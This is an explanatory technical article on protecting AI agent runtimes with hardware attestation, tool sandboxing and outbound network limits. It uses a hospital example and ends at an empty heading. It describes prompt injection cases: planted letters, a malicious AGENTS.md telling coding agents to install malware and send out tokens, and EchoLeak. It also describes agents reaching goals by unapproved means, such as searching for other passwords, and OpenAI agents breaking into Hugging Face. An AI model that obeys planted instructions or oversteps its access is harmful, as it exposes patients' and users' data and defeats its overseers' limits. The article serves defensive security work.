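# Hardware attestation, isolated tools and outbound network restriction for AI agent runtimes

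## What an agent runtime is and what the three controls protect against

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only turns text into more text, so it depends on the programs around it to look something up, send a message or change a file. These programs make up the agent runtime, which has three parts. The inference server holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and computes the model's output from them. The harness passes text to the model, reads the model's requests for action and hands them to other programs. The tools are the functions the model may request, such as a database query or a shell command (a line of text that the operating system runs as a program).

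Three controls can make such a runtime safer. Hardware attestation gives a remote party proof, signed by the processor, of which software a machine has started. Tool isolation keeps a tool from running arbitrary code or reaching the host machine. Outbound network restriction limits what the servers can send and to whom. A product with only one of these controls can still be unprotected against the dangers the other two address.

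### One request through the runtime

A hospital might license a language model from its developer and run it on servers in a rented data centre. The hospital's agent has three tools, which look up patient records, query a drug database and draft letters. A doctor asks the agent to write to a patient's family doctor about a new blood thinner, and to check the drug against the patient's other medicines.

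The harness assembles a prompt from the hospital's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the doctor's message, and sends it to the inference server. The server converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of words), runs them through the model's weights and returns new text. That text is either an answer for the doctor or a tool request, in this case to look up the patient's record. The harness calls the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the server. The cycle repeats for the drug database and then the letter tool, and ends when the model produces a message for the doctor with no tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, where a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

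The weights, which are the developer's property, stay on the inference server. They are on its disk, in its memory and in the memory of its GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. Neither the harness nor the tools need them.

Patient data spreads much further. After the first lookup, the record is in the tool's memory, in the harness, on the inference server and in the GPU. Bolin explains that Codex sends the conversation so far with every new request, mainly so that the server doesn't have to store anything between requests. A hospital agent built the same way would send the record to the inference server again at every later step. The GPU also keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, and these can remain after the request ends. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, cites a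 vulnerability called LeftoverLocals, which allowed one customer to reconstruct another's whole conversation from data left in shared GPU memory.

Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that open the record system and the drug database. The model doesn't need them to write a tool request, but something has to present them when the call goes out, and developers have made mistakes about where to keep them until then. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service that kept the harness, the credentials and any code the model wrote in one shared environment. To get the credentials, an attacker only had to make the model read that environment. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of the code's reach. For custom tools, they now sit in a separate vault, and a proxy (a go-between program) fetches them and makes the outside call, so even the harness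 never handles them.

### The machine underneath

None of this runs on hardware that the hospital owns. Data centres usually rent out virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer made of software, with its own operating system, that shares a physical machine with others. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them. On ordinary hardware, it can read everything inside them. A container is a lighter way to isolate programs. It gives a group of programs its own view of the files and the network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container.

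Checking such a machine remotely requires hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file of any size. If one character of the file changes, so does the hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key was used to sign exactly this message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, each key is used to sign the certificate for the next, starting from a root key that the checker already trusts, such as a chip maker's. In attestation, the processor signs hashes of the software the machine has loaded, and the certificate chain ties the signing key to the manufacturer.

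The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a particular security claim to hold. A bug in any of these parts could break the claim. Suppose a hospital rents a machine in a data centre, and the claim is that the data-centre operator cannot read patient records. On an ordinary machine, the trusted computing base includes the hypervisor, which the operator controls and could use to read the records, so the claim fails. Chip makers address this with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor whose memory is designed so that the operator and the host's software cannot read or alter it. With a TEE, the trusted computing base consists of the processor, its firmware and whatever the hospital chooses to run inside the TEE.

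### Whoever controls the host

TEEs exist to protect against the data-centre operator and anyone who has acquired the operator's powers, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Forough and colleagues assume this adversary controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software, the scheduling of work, the storage snapshots and any unencrypted network path. At the hospital, the adversary could copy the developer's weights, the patients' records and the database passwords. They could also rewrite a reply from the drug database on its way back to the harness, making a dangerous combination of medicines look safe.

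Filters on the model's input and output don't prevent this, because they run on top of the layer that the adversary controls. A TEE does help, and attestation lets the hospital or the model's developer confirm that the TEE is genuine and holds the expected software before sending it anything secret. But the operator can still refuse to run the machine or give it too little computing power. Another customer on the same hardware, with no control over the hypervisor, may still learn something from timing and memory traffic, and the survey rates protection against such leaks as partial. And if somebody tampered with the weights before the processor measured them, the altered weights will still pass attestation and run.

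### An outsider who plants instructions

Another adversary needs no access to the data centre, only a way to write something that the agent will later read. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means hiding instructions in such material, which the model then follows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it for interview.

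His title compares prompt injection to an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. But a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can talk it into misusing them. He advises assuming that the attack will sometimes work and asking what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

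For the hospital, the obvious place to hide an instruction is a referral letter that a clerk scans into the patient's record. The instruction might tell the agent to look up a different patient and copy that person's diagnosis into the letter it is drafting. An attacker could also plant text in the drug database. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, covers malicious text in a medical knowledge base from which the model retrieves. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of medical systems that use several agents, points out that the planted text need not be an instruction. A false clinical judgment in the record can also do damage, and because every agent reads the same record, none of them has a clean copy to check it against.

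*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from late 2025. Contestants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a tool's reply. To win, they generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final message to the user. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the whole preceding conversation, which a real attacker seldom can, so the paper treats these rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange.

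Newer models resist prompt injection better, some of them much better, so the 2025 rates are out of date. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relays test results in which attackers with fifteen attempts beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own system card, which reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser.

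However, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success well above the single-attempt rate. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt worked 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts worked 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the fifteen-attempt rate would be about 38%. The measured rate is lower, presumably because some scenarios resist every attempt. Success also depends on the attacker's skill. In a replica of the competition, OpenAI set GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find such attacks, against its older GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human attackers in 13%. Schneier welcomes the progress but holds that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. A hospital that processes thousands of outside letters should plan for some prompt injections to succeed.

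The damage a successful injection can do depends on the agent's tools. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* relays a security vendor's account of a file found in a customer's downloads folder. The file was named AGENTS.md, a name that coding agents treat as a source of instructions. It contained instructions to install a malicious software package and send out the user's session tokens. The vendor says it reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. Both agents can run shell commands. The hospital's agent has only three narrow tools, so it cannot install anything, even if a letter contains instructions to do so.

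### The model itself

The remaining adversary is the model itself when, without any attacker involved, it pursues a legitimate task by means that nobody approved. For example, if the record lookup fails because the doctor lacks permission for that ward, a model with a shell might search the disk for another password and use it to finish the letter. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since written that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its production systems at the time would have prevented the break-in.

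Anthropic advises keeping an agent's access token where the model's code cannot reach it. This avoids a weakness in the usual precaution of giving the agent a token with narrow permissions, which depends on guessing what the model cannot do with that token. The guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

A model may send a tool a request that should be refused, either because it is following a planted instruction or because it has found its own shortcut. A control that refuses the request works in both cases, without anyone having to determine the cause. This is a considerable advantage because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's motives.

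### Which control answers which adversary

| Adversary | Attestation with a TEE | Isolated tools | Outbound network restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the host | Main defence: closes memory to the operator and reveals altered software | No defence: the operator controls the layer below the sandbox | No defence: the operator controls the network |
| Outsider who plants instructions | No defence | Limits what a misled model can do | Limits where it can send data |
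| Model using unapproved means | No defence: shows which model is running, not what it will do | Limits which means are available | Limits which outside systems it can reach |

Vendors' marketing is often unclear about the first column. Attestation does not stop prompt injection. If a poisoned referral letter causes the agent to copy out the wrong patient's diagnosis, the processor will still produce a valid attestation, because the harness and model are the expected ones. Forough and colleagues similarly note that a TEE will faithfully execute a model with bad goals. The TEE prevents the operator from reading the patient's record in memory, but the agent can still put that record into a letter.

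A tool sandbox, by contrast, is an isolated environment that confines a tool or code written by the model. It does not protect what runs inside it from the host's operator, who can read the memory of an ordinary container or virtual machine. It also covers only the tools that run inside it. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, while tools that the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

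Network restriction matters most when the other defences against an outsider have failed. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, which the survey describes, a single malicious email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Blocking connections to unknown destinations might have kept the data from leaving, unless the attacker could route it through a permitted destination.

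The columns also depend on one another. A tool sandbox and an outbound proxy, the program that a sandbox's network requests must pass through, are both software. If both run on the host outside the TEE, the operator can switch them off and the signed evidence from the inference server will look the same. The model's developer may want proof, before it hands over its weights, that the hospital's agent has three tools and can reach only a short list of addresses. For that, the processor has to measure the harness, the tool definitions and the network rules as well as the inference server, and the developer has to know what those measurements should be.

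## How a machine proves which software it has started

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a record of the software the machine has loaded, and a distant party compares that record with values it approved in advance. The hardware signs with a private key that neither the machine's operator nor its ordinary software should be able to read. In the hospital example, the model's developer checks the record signed by the rented inference server's hardware.

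*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual terms for attestation. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The paper distinguishes trust, which is one party's choice about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system that can inform that choice. Attestation gives the developer evidence about the server, but the developer still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

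### How it differs from older safeguards

With secure boot, each program in the startup sequence checks the signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is missing or wrong. Nobody outside the machine learns the result. A server with secure boot might start a two-year-old kernel that has a valid signature and a well-known security hole. A developer who received an attested hash of that kernel could reject it. A server with secure boot switched off can still pass attestation if it started the approved software.

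In code signing, a publisher signs a program so that anyone can check who released it and whether it has changed since. The signature doesn't establish that a particular machine is running the program. The rented machine could have a correctly signed inference server on its disk while a modified copy in memory answers requests. Attestation doesn't need a publisher's signature, because the developer can approve an unsigned program by its hash.

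Login authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection. A web server does this with a certificate when it sets up TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, 2026) points out that a server still has its certificate after an intruder has taken it over. Conversely, an attacker might rent a genuine confidential VM (a whole virtual machine inside a TEE) and start the approved inference server on it. The software would pass attestation even though an attacker was operating the machine.

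Disk encryption protects data from someone who steals the disk. Once the machine has unlocked the disk, malicious software on it can read the files like any other program. A machine with an unencrypted disk can pass attestation, and a thief who removes the disk can read its data.

An agent's own log of its actions is no substitute either, even if the harness signs every entry. Sokolov (2026) observes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the software under suspicion writes this log. If someone replaced the model, the entries would still have valid signatures.

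### Measured boot

The record that the hardware signs comes from measured boot, in which each program hashes the next one and stores the hash, called a measurement, before starting it. When the machine powers on, the processor runs code from read-only memory. This code measures the bootloader, the program that finds and starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure the inference server.

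Each program has to be measured before it starts. Otherwise a malicious bootloader could run first and supply the hash of a clean copy. Measured boot records the bootloader's true hash before the bootloader gains control. The bootloader can still record a false hash for the kernel, but the verifier, the party that checks the record, will find the bootloader's unfamiliar hash and can disregard everything recorded after it.

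The code in read-only memory runs first, so no earlier code can measure it, and the chip maker has to vouch for it instead. This makes it a root of trust, meaning that every later claim about the machine depends on it. Measured boot does not block any software from running. A malicious kernel still starts, but a remote party that later sees its hash can withhold a secret.

The hashes go into special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means replacing the old value according to a fixed rule:

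new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine or virtual machine restarts.

A toy version of H shows the effect. It writes the old value and the measurement side by side as a four-digit number, divides that number by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the bootloader's measurement is 12, the kernel's is 45 and the inference server's is 78, and the register starts at 00.

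| Startup sequence | After first step | After second step | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader 12, kernel 45, inference server 78 | 0012 → 12 | 1245 → 81 | 8178 → 30 |
| Same order, but with an altered kernel, 46 | 0012 → 12 | 1246 → 82 | 8278 → 33 |
| Same programs, but with the last two swapped | 0012 → 12 | 1278 → 17 | 1745 → 96 |

A single final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they start. The order matters because a program that starts early can interfere with anything that starts after it.

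The toy hash is easy to cheat. An attacker with the altered kernel could record 75 for the inference server instead of 78. Because 8275 also leaves a remainder of 30, the register would hold the expected value. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

### What the chips measure and sign

The oldest of the common devices is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, or firmware that does the same job. It holds the registers and signs them, but as Birkholz and colleagues note, it doesn't collect measurements itself, so other components have to supply them. A TPM also doesn't encrypt the machine's memory, so an operator could read the patient records on a server even if its TPM evidence was valid.

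Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP combine measurement with isolation. When the hypervisor creates a confidential VM, it loads the initial contents into protected memory. Before the VM runs, the processor's security firmware hashes these contents to produce the launch measurement. The hypervisor cannot substitute other contents without changing the measurement.

| | TPM | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
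| Subject of the evidence | The machine's startup sequence | One confidential VM | One confidential VM |
| Launch measurement | None | Hash of the VM's initial contents | Hash of the VM's initial contents |
| Registers that software can extend | Usually 24 | 4 | None |
| Field for caller-supplied data | Yes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| What signs | The TPM, with its attestation key | Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program on the same machine | AMD's secure processor, a separate core on the chip |

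The initial contents are often only the VM's firmware, the code that starts its operating system. On TDX, this firmware can extend the registers with the hash of the kernel, and later programs can add their own. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so its users can either put the kernel's hash into the initial contents, where the launch measurement covers it, or run a software TPM inside the VM. If the inference server uses a GPU, the GPU produces separate evidence, which the verifier also has to check.

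Software inside the VM can put a value of its own, such as the hash of a key, in the field for caller-supplied data. The hardware signs the value without interpreting it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence containing a key's hash doesn't establish that the VM generated the key properly or that nobody else has a copy.

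### The exchange, step by step

In the RATS architecture, the attester is the machine being examined, here the hospital's rented inference server. The verifier checks the attester's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The relying party here is the developer, who might use an outside service as the verifier.

1. The developer sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. This prevents replay, in which an attacker records evidence from a machine in good condition and presents it again after tampering with the machine.

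2. Software on the server places the nonce in the field for caller-supplied data and requests evidence. The hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements and its own firmware version. Anyone who alters a measurement on the way to the verifier will invalidate the signature.

3. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain to the chip maker's root key. This exposes an attacker who imitates a TEE in ordinary software and signs with a home-made key. The verifier also has to check whether the chip maker has revoked any certificate in the chain.

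4. The verifier compares the firmware version with the oldest one it accepts, which excludes genuine chips whose firmware has known holes. On SEV-SNP, the usual signing key is derived partly from the firmware version, so old firmware should not be able to sign as if it were new. The verifier must also look at the VM's settings. TDX and SEV-SNP both have a debugging mode that lets the host read the VM's memory, and an operator could start the approved software in that mode.

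5. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it has approved in advance. This catches modified software.

6. The verifier signs a result and sends it to the developer, who decides whether to release the key to the weights. The verifier's signature prevents an attacker from forging an approval.

In this version, which Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier. In their passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to one relying party after another. Mihalcea considers background checks essential where freshness matters most, and passports better for speed or when the verifier may be unreachable. A background check also reduces privacy, because an outside verifier learns who is connecting to which machine and when.

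Sokolov tried some of these checks on an emulated TPM, with a stand-in for an AI model's measurement in one register. The checking program accepted the original state with a fresh nonce. It detected a mismatch when he changed the model's measurement, and it rejected old evidence replayed against a new nonce. He also bound the evidence to a record of the agent's action, and the check failed when he substituted a different outcome. The test shows that the protocol works as designed, but it used no real TPM or model file, so it doesn't show whether actual hardware is secure.

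A nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence recently, but the measurements inside may date from the last startup, months before. Timestamps could reveal the measurements' age, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have to get the time from an outside clock they cannot trust. The architecture also allows an epoch ID, a shared number that a distributor replaces at intervals, so that each verifier doesn't have to keep track of its own nonces. But an attacker who delays delivery of the new number can get evidence from an earlier period accepted as fresh.

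### Where reference values come from

A measurement on TDX or SEV-SNP is a 48-byte string that does not itself identify the software that produced it, so the verifier needs a list that matches approved software to its measurements. Birkholz and colleagues say that a "reference value provider", typically a manufacturer, should supply this list. They say little about how, because the topic was outside their working group's remit at the time. A later draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* adds some detail.

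The software in an agent runtime comes from many suppliers. The cloud provider may supply the VM's firmware, a Linux distributor the kernel, the model's developer the inference server, and the hospital its own harness and tools. Each supplier can publish hashes of its releases, but an outsider then has to trust the supplier about what each release contains.

Reproducible builds remove some of that dependence. Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different files, because the compiler includes the time, a folder name or an arbitrary ordering of parts. In a reproducible build, programmers remove these differences so that anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file. An auditor can then read the source, compile it and compare the file's hash with the one in the evidence. The auditor can still miss problems in the source, and many vendors don't give access to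 it.

A public log makes it harder for a publisher to secretly give one customer a version with a back door. The publisher enters the hash of every release in a log that permits additions but no deletions, and customers refuse software that isn't in it. The publisher then has to log the special version's hash too, where outsiders can see it and ask what it is. This works only if someone watches the log, and the log cannot show that a release is free of bugs.

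Updates multiply the number of register values a verifier must accept. If three firmware versions, four kernels and five inference servers are in use at once, one register can end up with 60 acceptable final values. The verifier does not have to list them all if the machine also sends an event log, which lists the individual measurements in order. The log needs no signature of its own because the verifier repeats the extend calculation and checks that the result matches the signed register value. The verifier can then compare each entry with a list of only 12 approved components. The SEV-SNP launch measurement cannot be divided up like this, and even a change in the number of virtual processors alters it.

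After a security fix, the verifier should remove the faulty version from its list of approved software, or an attacker could start that version and still pass the check. If the verifier removes it too soon, servers that haven't updated yet will lose access to their keys. Anyone who can edit the list can approve any software, so the list needs as much protection as the signing keys.

The measurements may also leave out the parts that matter most for an agent. Sokolov points out that attesting to a particular model, as opposed to a startup configuration, requires someone to arrange for the model file to be measured, and that not every deployment does this. The hospital's list of tools and its network rules may also be in an ordinary configuration file that nothing measures.

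### From valid evidence to a conclusion about the software

Once the verifier has accepted the evidence, the developer would like to conclude that the approved software is running on the server it is connected to. That conclusion requires six premises:

1. The signing key is in a genuine processor, and nobody has copied it. Researchers have extracted such keys from real machines.
2. The processor and its firmware measure correctly and keep the host out of the VM.
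3. The measurements cover everything that determines what the software does, including its configuration.
4. The reference values belong to the software that the developer meant to approve.
5. The software has not changed since it was measured.
6. The evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

Approved software with a fault can satisfy all six. For example, the inference server might have a bug that writes patient records to an unprotected log file. The evidence would correctly show that the approved software was running, but the records would still leak. Attestation establishes only which program is running, so someone has to inspect the program to establish whether it is safe. An approved harness with a shell tool is an extreme case, since its measurement stays the same whatever commands the model writes.

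Software that changes after measurement breaks the fifth premise. An attacker might send the inference server a malformed request that exploits a bug and runs new code in the server's memory. The registers would still hold the hashes from startup, so if the developer sent a new nonce, the hardware would sign the old values again.

The kernel can partly protect files on disk by checking each block as it reads it against a table of hashes, and the measurement can cover that table. Memory is harder to protect. Mihalcea writes that, to the knowledge of the draft's contributors, no current system guarantees that a machine changes only in ways the relying party accepts. Frequent attestation shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed, provided that something measures the software again each time. Even then, the machine can change between the check and the next action. In one of the draft's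 use cases, an AI agent would have to present fresh evidence of its current permissions and enabled capabilities over the existing connection before making a payment or running a privileged command.

### Evidence relayed from another machine

The sixth premise fails if an attacker intercepts the developer's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine server and passes back the server's fresh evidence. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, so the developer sends the key to the attacker.

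The usual defence is to tie the evidence to the encrypted connection. Software in the TEE generates a key pair for the connection and puts a hash of the public key into the evidence's field for caller-supplied data. An attacker can still forward the evidence but cannot complete the connection without the matching private key.

This defence doesn't prove whose machine is answering. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a draft proposed at the IETF, both of which send evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client therefore never checks the server's identity, and an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. If one such TEE is compromised, the attacker could use it against every client of that software. Mihalcea's draft therefore calls for attestation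 in addition to the ordinary certificate, and for evidence that identifies the particular machine.

The private key can also leak. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI models in confidential VMs. In versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, the evidence was tied to a temporary key but not to the connection itself. An attacker who obtained that key could relay the connection, and the client would accept it as genuine. Getting the key would require physical access to the server or a way to make the processor leak secrets. That is difficult, though a data-centre operator already has physical access. There was no patch when the entry appeared.

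Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, three of whom are credited with finding the flaw or related ones, argue that the problem affects more than one product. They examined seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, found all seven insecure once the temporary key had leaked. According to the group, preventing relays requires tying the evidence to a secret that the client and server share, and a newer IETF draft still doesn't do so, although it changed how it ties evidence to the connection. They recommend sending the evidence after the handshake instead. The group is campaigning against attestation during the handshake, but some vendors have accepted its criticism. Privasys, for example, abandoned that design in two of its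 products in September 2026.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, work out what an attacker needs for a relay. Let T be possession of the credential that identifies the service, R access to a running TEE that passes the client's checks, and B a copy of the secret key that the evidence endorses. Provided the attacker can read what the client sends, either of two combinations is enough:

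T and R → successful relay

T and B → successful relay

The combination of T and B works from an ordinary computer. In some products, a single key both identifies the service and appears in the evidence, so anyone who steals that key has both T and B.

The same paper presents a tool called TLSLatch, which ties the evidence to a temporary value that the server creates for each connection. It holds back the client's data until the evidence passes verification. An attacker can then no longer get B by stealing the service's long-term key, though one with T and R could still succeed. In the paper's own tests on Chinese-made Hygon processors, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing product that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

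The IETF has set up a working group to standardise how evidence is tied to TLS connections. Its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for fresh evidence tied to each TLS 1.3 connection, no changes to TLS's existing messages, and formal analysis alongside the design work. In July 2026, the group's statement of goals was still a draft. For now, the model's developer has to find out how each product ties its evidence to the connection, because two products can send identical evidence while only one prevents an attacker from relaying it.

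## Including the GPU in the proof and releasing keys only after it

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the memory attached to the CPU, but a GPU has its own memory. The weights, prompts and intermediate results must be unencrypted there for the GPU to work on them.

On an ordinary server, the data-centre operator can reach that memory without touching the confidential VM. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) explain that a host administrator can freely read and change the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The operator could also record data as it crosses PCIe, and researchers have reconstructed models from such recordings. The processor's evidence would stay valid because it covers only the VM.

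A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Intel processors alone, and TDX reduced throughput by about 5% to 11%. When the processor handled few requests at once, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much for the same output. But the 70-billion-parameter version was slower than their target of one word every 200 milliseconds, about the speed at which people read.

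### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The mode works only with a confidential VM on the CPU. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced the design together from open-source driver code, patents and experiments on an H100 in an AMD server.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device key into the GPU's fuses, which nobody can rewrite, and issues a certificate for it. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read this key.

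2. At startup, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and the firmware's measurements, and signs a certificate for that key with the device key.

3. The driver in the confidential VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a buffer that the host can also see. The GPU fetches the data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it. Each channel keeps a counter, so replayed data fails the check.

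4. The GPU stores the decrypted data in a protected region of its memory, which a firewall closes to the host. The firewall also hides most control registers. In a scan of the H100's registers, 7.94% of the fields returned values in ordinary mode and 0.02% in confidential mode.

5. Software in the VM requests the GPU's evidence, a report with 64 measurement records signed with the attestation key. It follows five certificates to NVIDIA's root key, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the VM can allow the GPU to accept work.

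NVIDIA issues the certificates, keeps the revocation list and supplies the reference values. Most of the firmware is closed, so an outside auditor cannot rebuild it from source and compare hashes.

The researchers also found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left the queue's bookkeeping in memory that the host could read and change. An operator could watch when commands were waiting and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. The duration of a transfer could reveal something about its size. The researchers could not establish how well the mode protects the main path for weights and prompts, because that path runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

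### Several GPUs, and the change from Hopper to Blackwell

A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. Chrapek and colleagues note that linking confidential VMs with one H100 each forces the traffic through the CPUs, at about 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40. For larger models, NVIDIA (2025) offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one VM eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

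Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink as well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an 11% to 18% loss in raw bandwidth between B200 GPUs. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long.

Accounts differ on whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that Blackwell's B100 does, unlike the H100, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid describe the B200's memory as encrypted but tested only its speed. If the memory is unencrypted, the firewall still keeps out the host's software, but someone able to probe the memory chips could read the weights.

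Each GPU has its own device key, so the verifier needs evidence from every GPU the model uses. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its reference architecture, all the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode, and a VM that uses more than one of them must use them all. The hospital therefore could not rent two of a server's eight GPUs for a confidential model and leave the rest to other customers.

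### Accelerators with and without their own protection

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, compares two ways of bringing an accelerator (a GPU or other AI chip) inside the protected boundary.

With native support, the accelerator itself isolates the computation, decrypts its inputs and signs evidence. In the most minimal version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU forwards data it cannot read. NVIDIA's design needs a TEE on both the CPU and the GPU. Software in the confidential VM decrypts the weights, and the driver encrypts them again for the GPU, so the VM's operating system is part of the trusted computing base.

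The alternative is to connect a TEE on the processor to an accelerator that has no such features. The builder can use hardware rules that let only the TEE's processor cores reach the accelerator, or treat a whole VM as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it. Data then crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper calls the approach "not airtight". The builder also has to isolate and encrypt the accelerator's memory and switch off its debugging features.

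A bridge can keep out other software on the host, but it is a poor defence against a data-centre operator, who can attach a recording device to the connection. The developer also gets no signed evidence from the accelerator and has to rely on the processor's evidence that trustworthy software set up the bridge.

### Valid evidence from two different machines

Even with native support, the verifier has to check that the processor's evidence and the GPU's evidence come from the same server. Suppose the operator has two servers. Server A runs the approved confidential VM, but its GPU is in ordinary mode. Server B has a genuine GPU in confidential mode. If the verifier checks the evidence separately, the operator can submit the processor's evidence from A and the GPU's from B. Both pass because each has a valid signature, approved measurements and the right nonce. The developer then releases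 the key to server A, and the operator reads the weights from A's unprotected GPU.

The approved software in the VM can prevent this if it checks the GPU itself and sends the weights only over its encrypted session with that GPU. The verifier then needs proof that this software collected the GPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the report in the caller-supplied data field of the TDX evidence. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of the report. The operator cannot substitute another GPU's report afterwards without invalidating the processor's signature.

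This nesting proves which report the VM submitted, but not that the GPU is in the same server, so the VM's software still has to reject a report forwarded from elsewhere. The same system requires later requests to come from the VM's original IP address, which makes moving the VM harder, but an operator who controls the network can reassign addresses.

Other designs check that components are on the same physical machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) ties a confidential VM's evidence to the server's TPM to show that both come from the same chassis. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses keys that two protected programs can both derive only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce, and the other can decrypt it only if no relay has taken place. Neither method by itself establishes which GPU is attached.

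### Releasing the key to the weights

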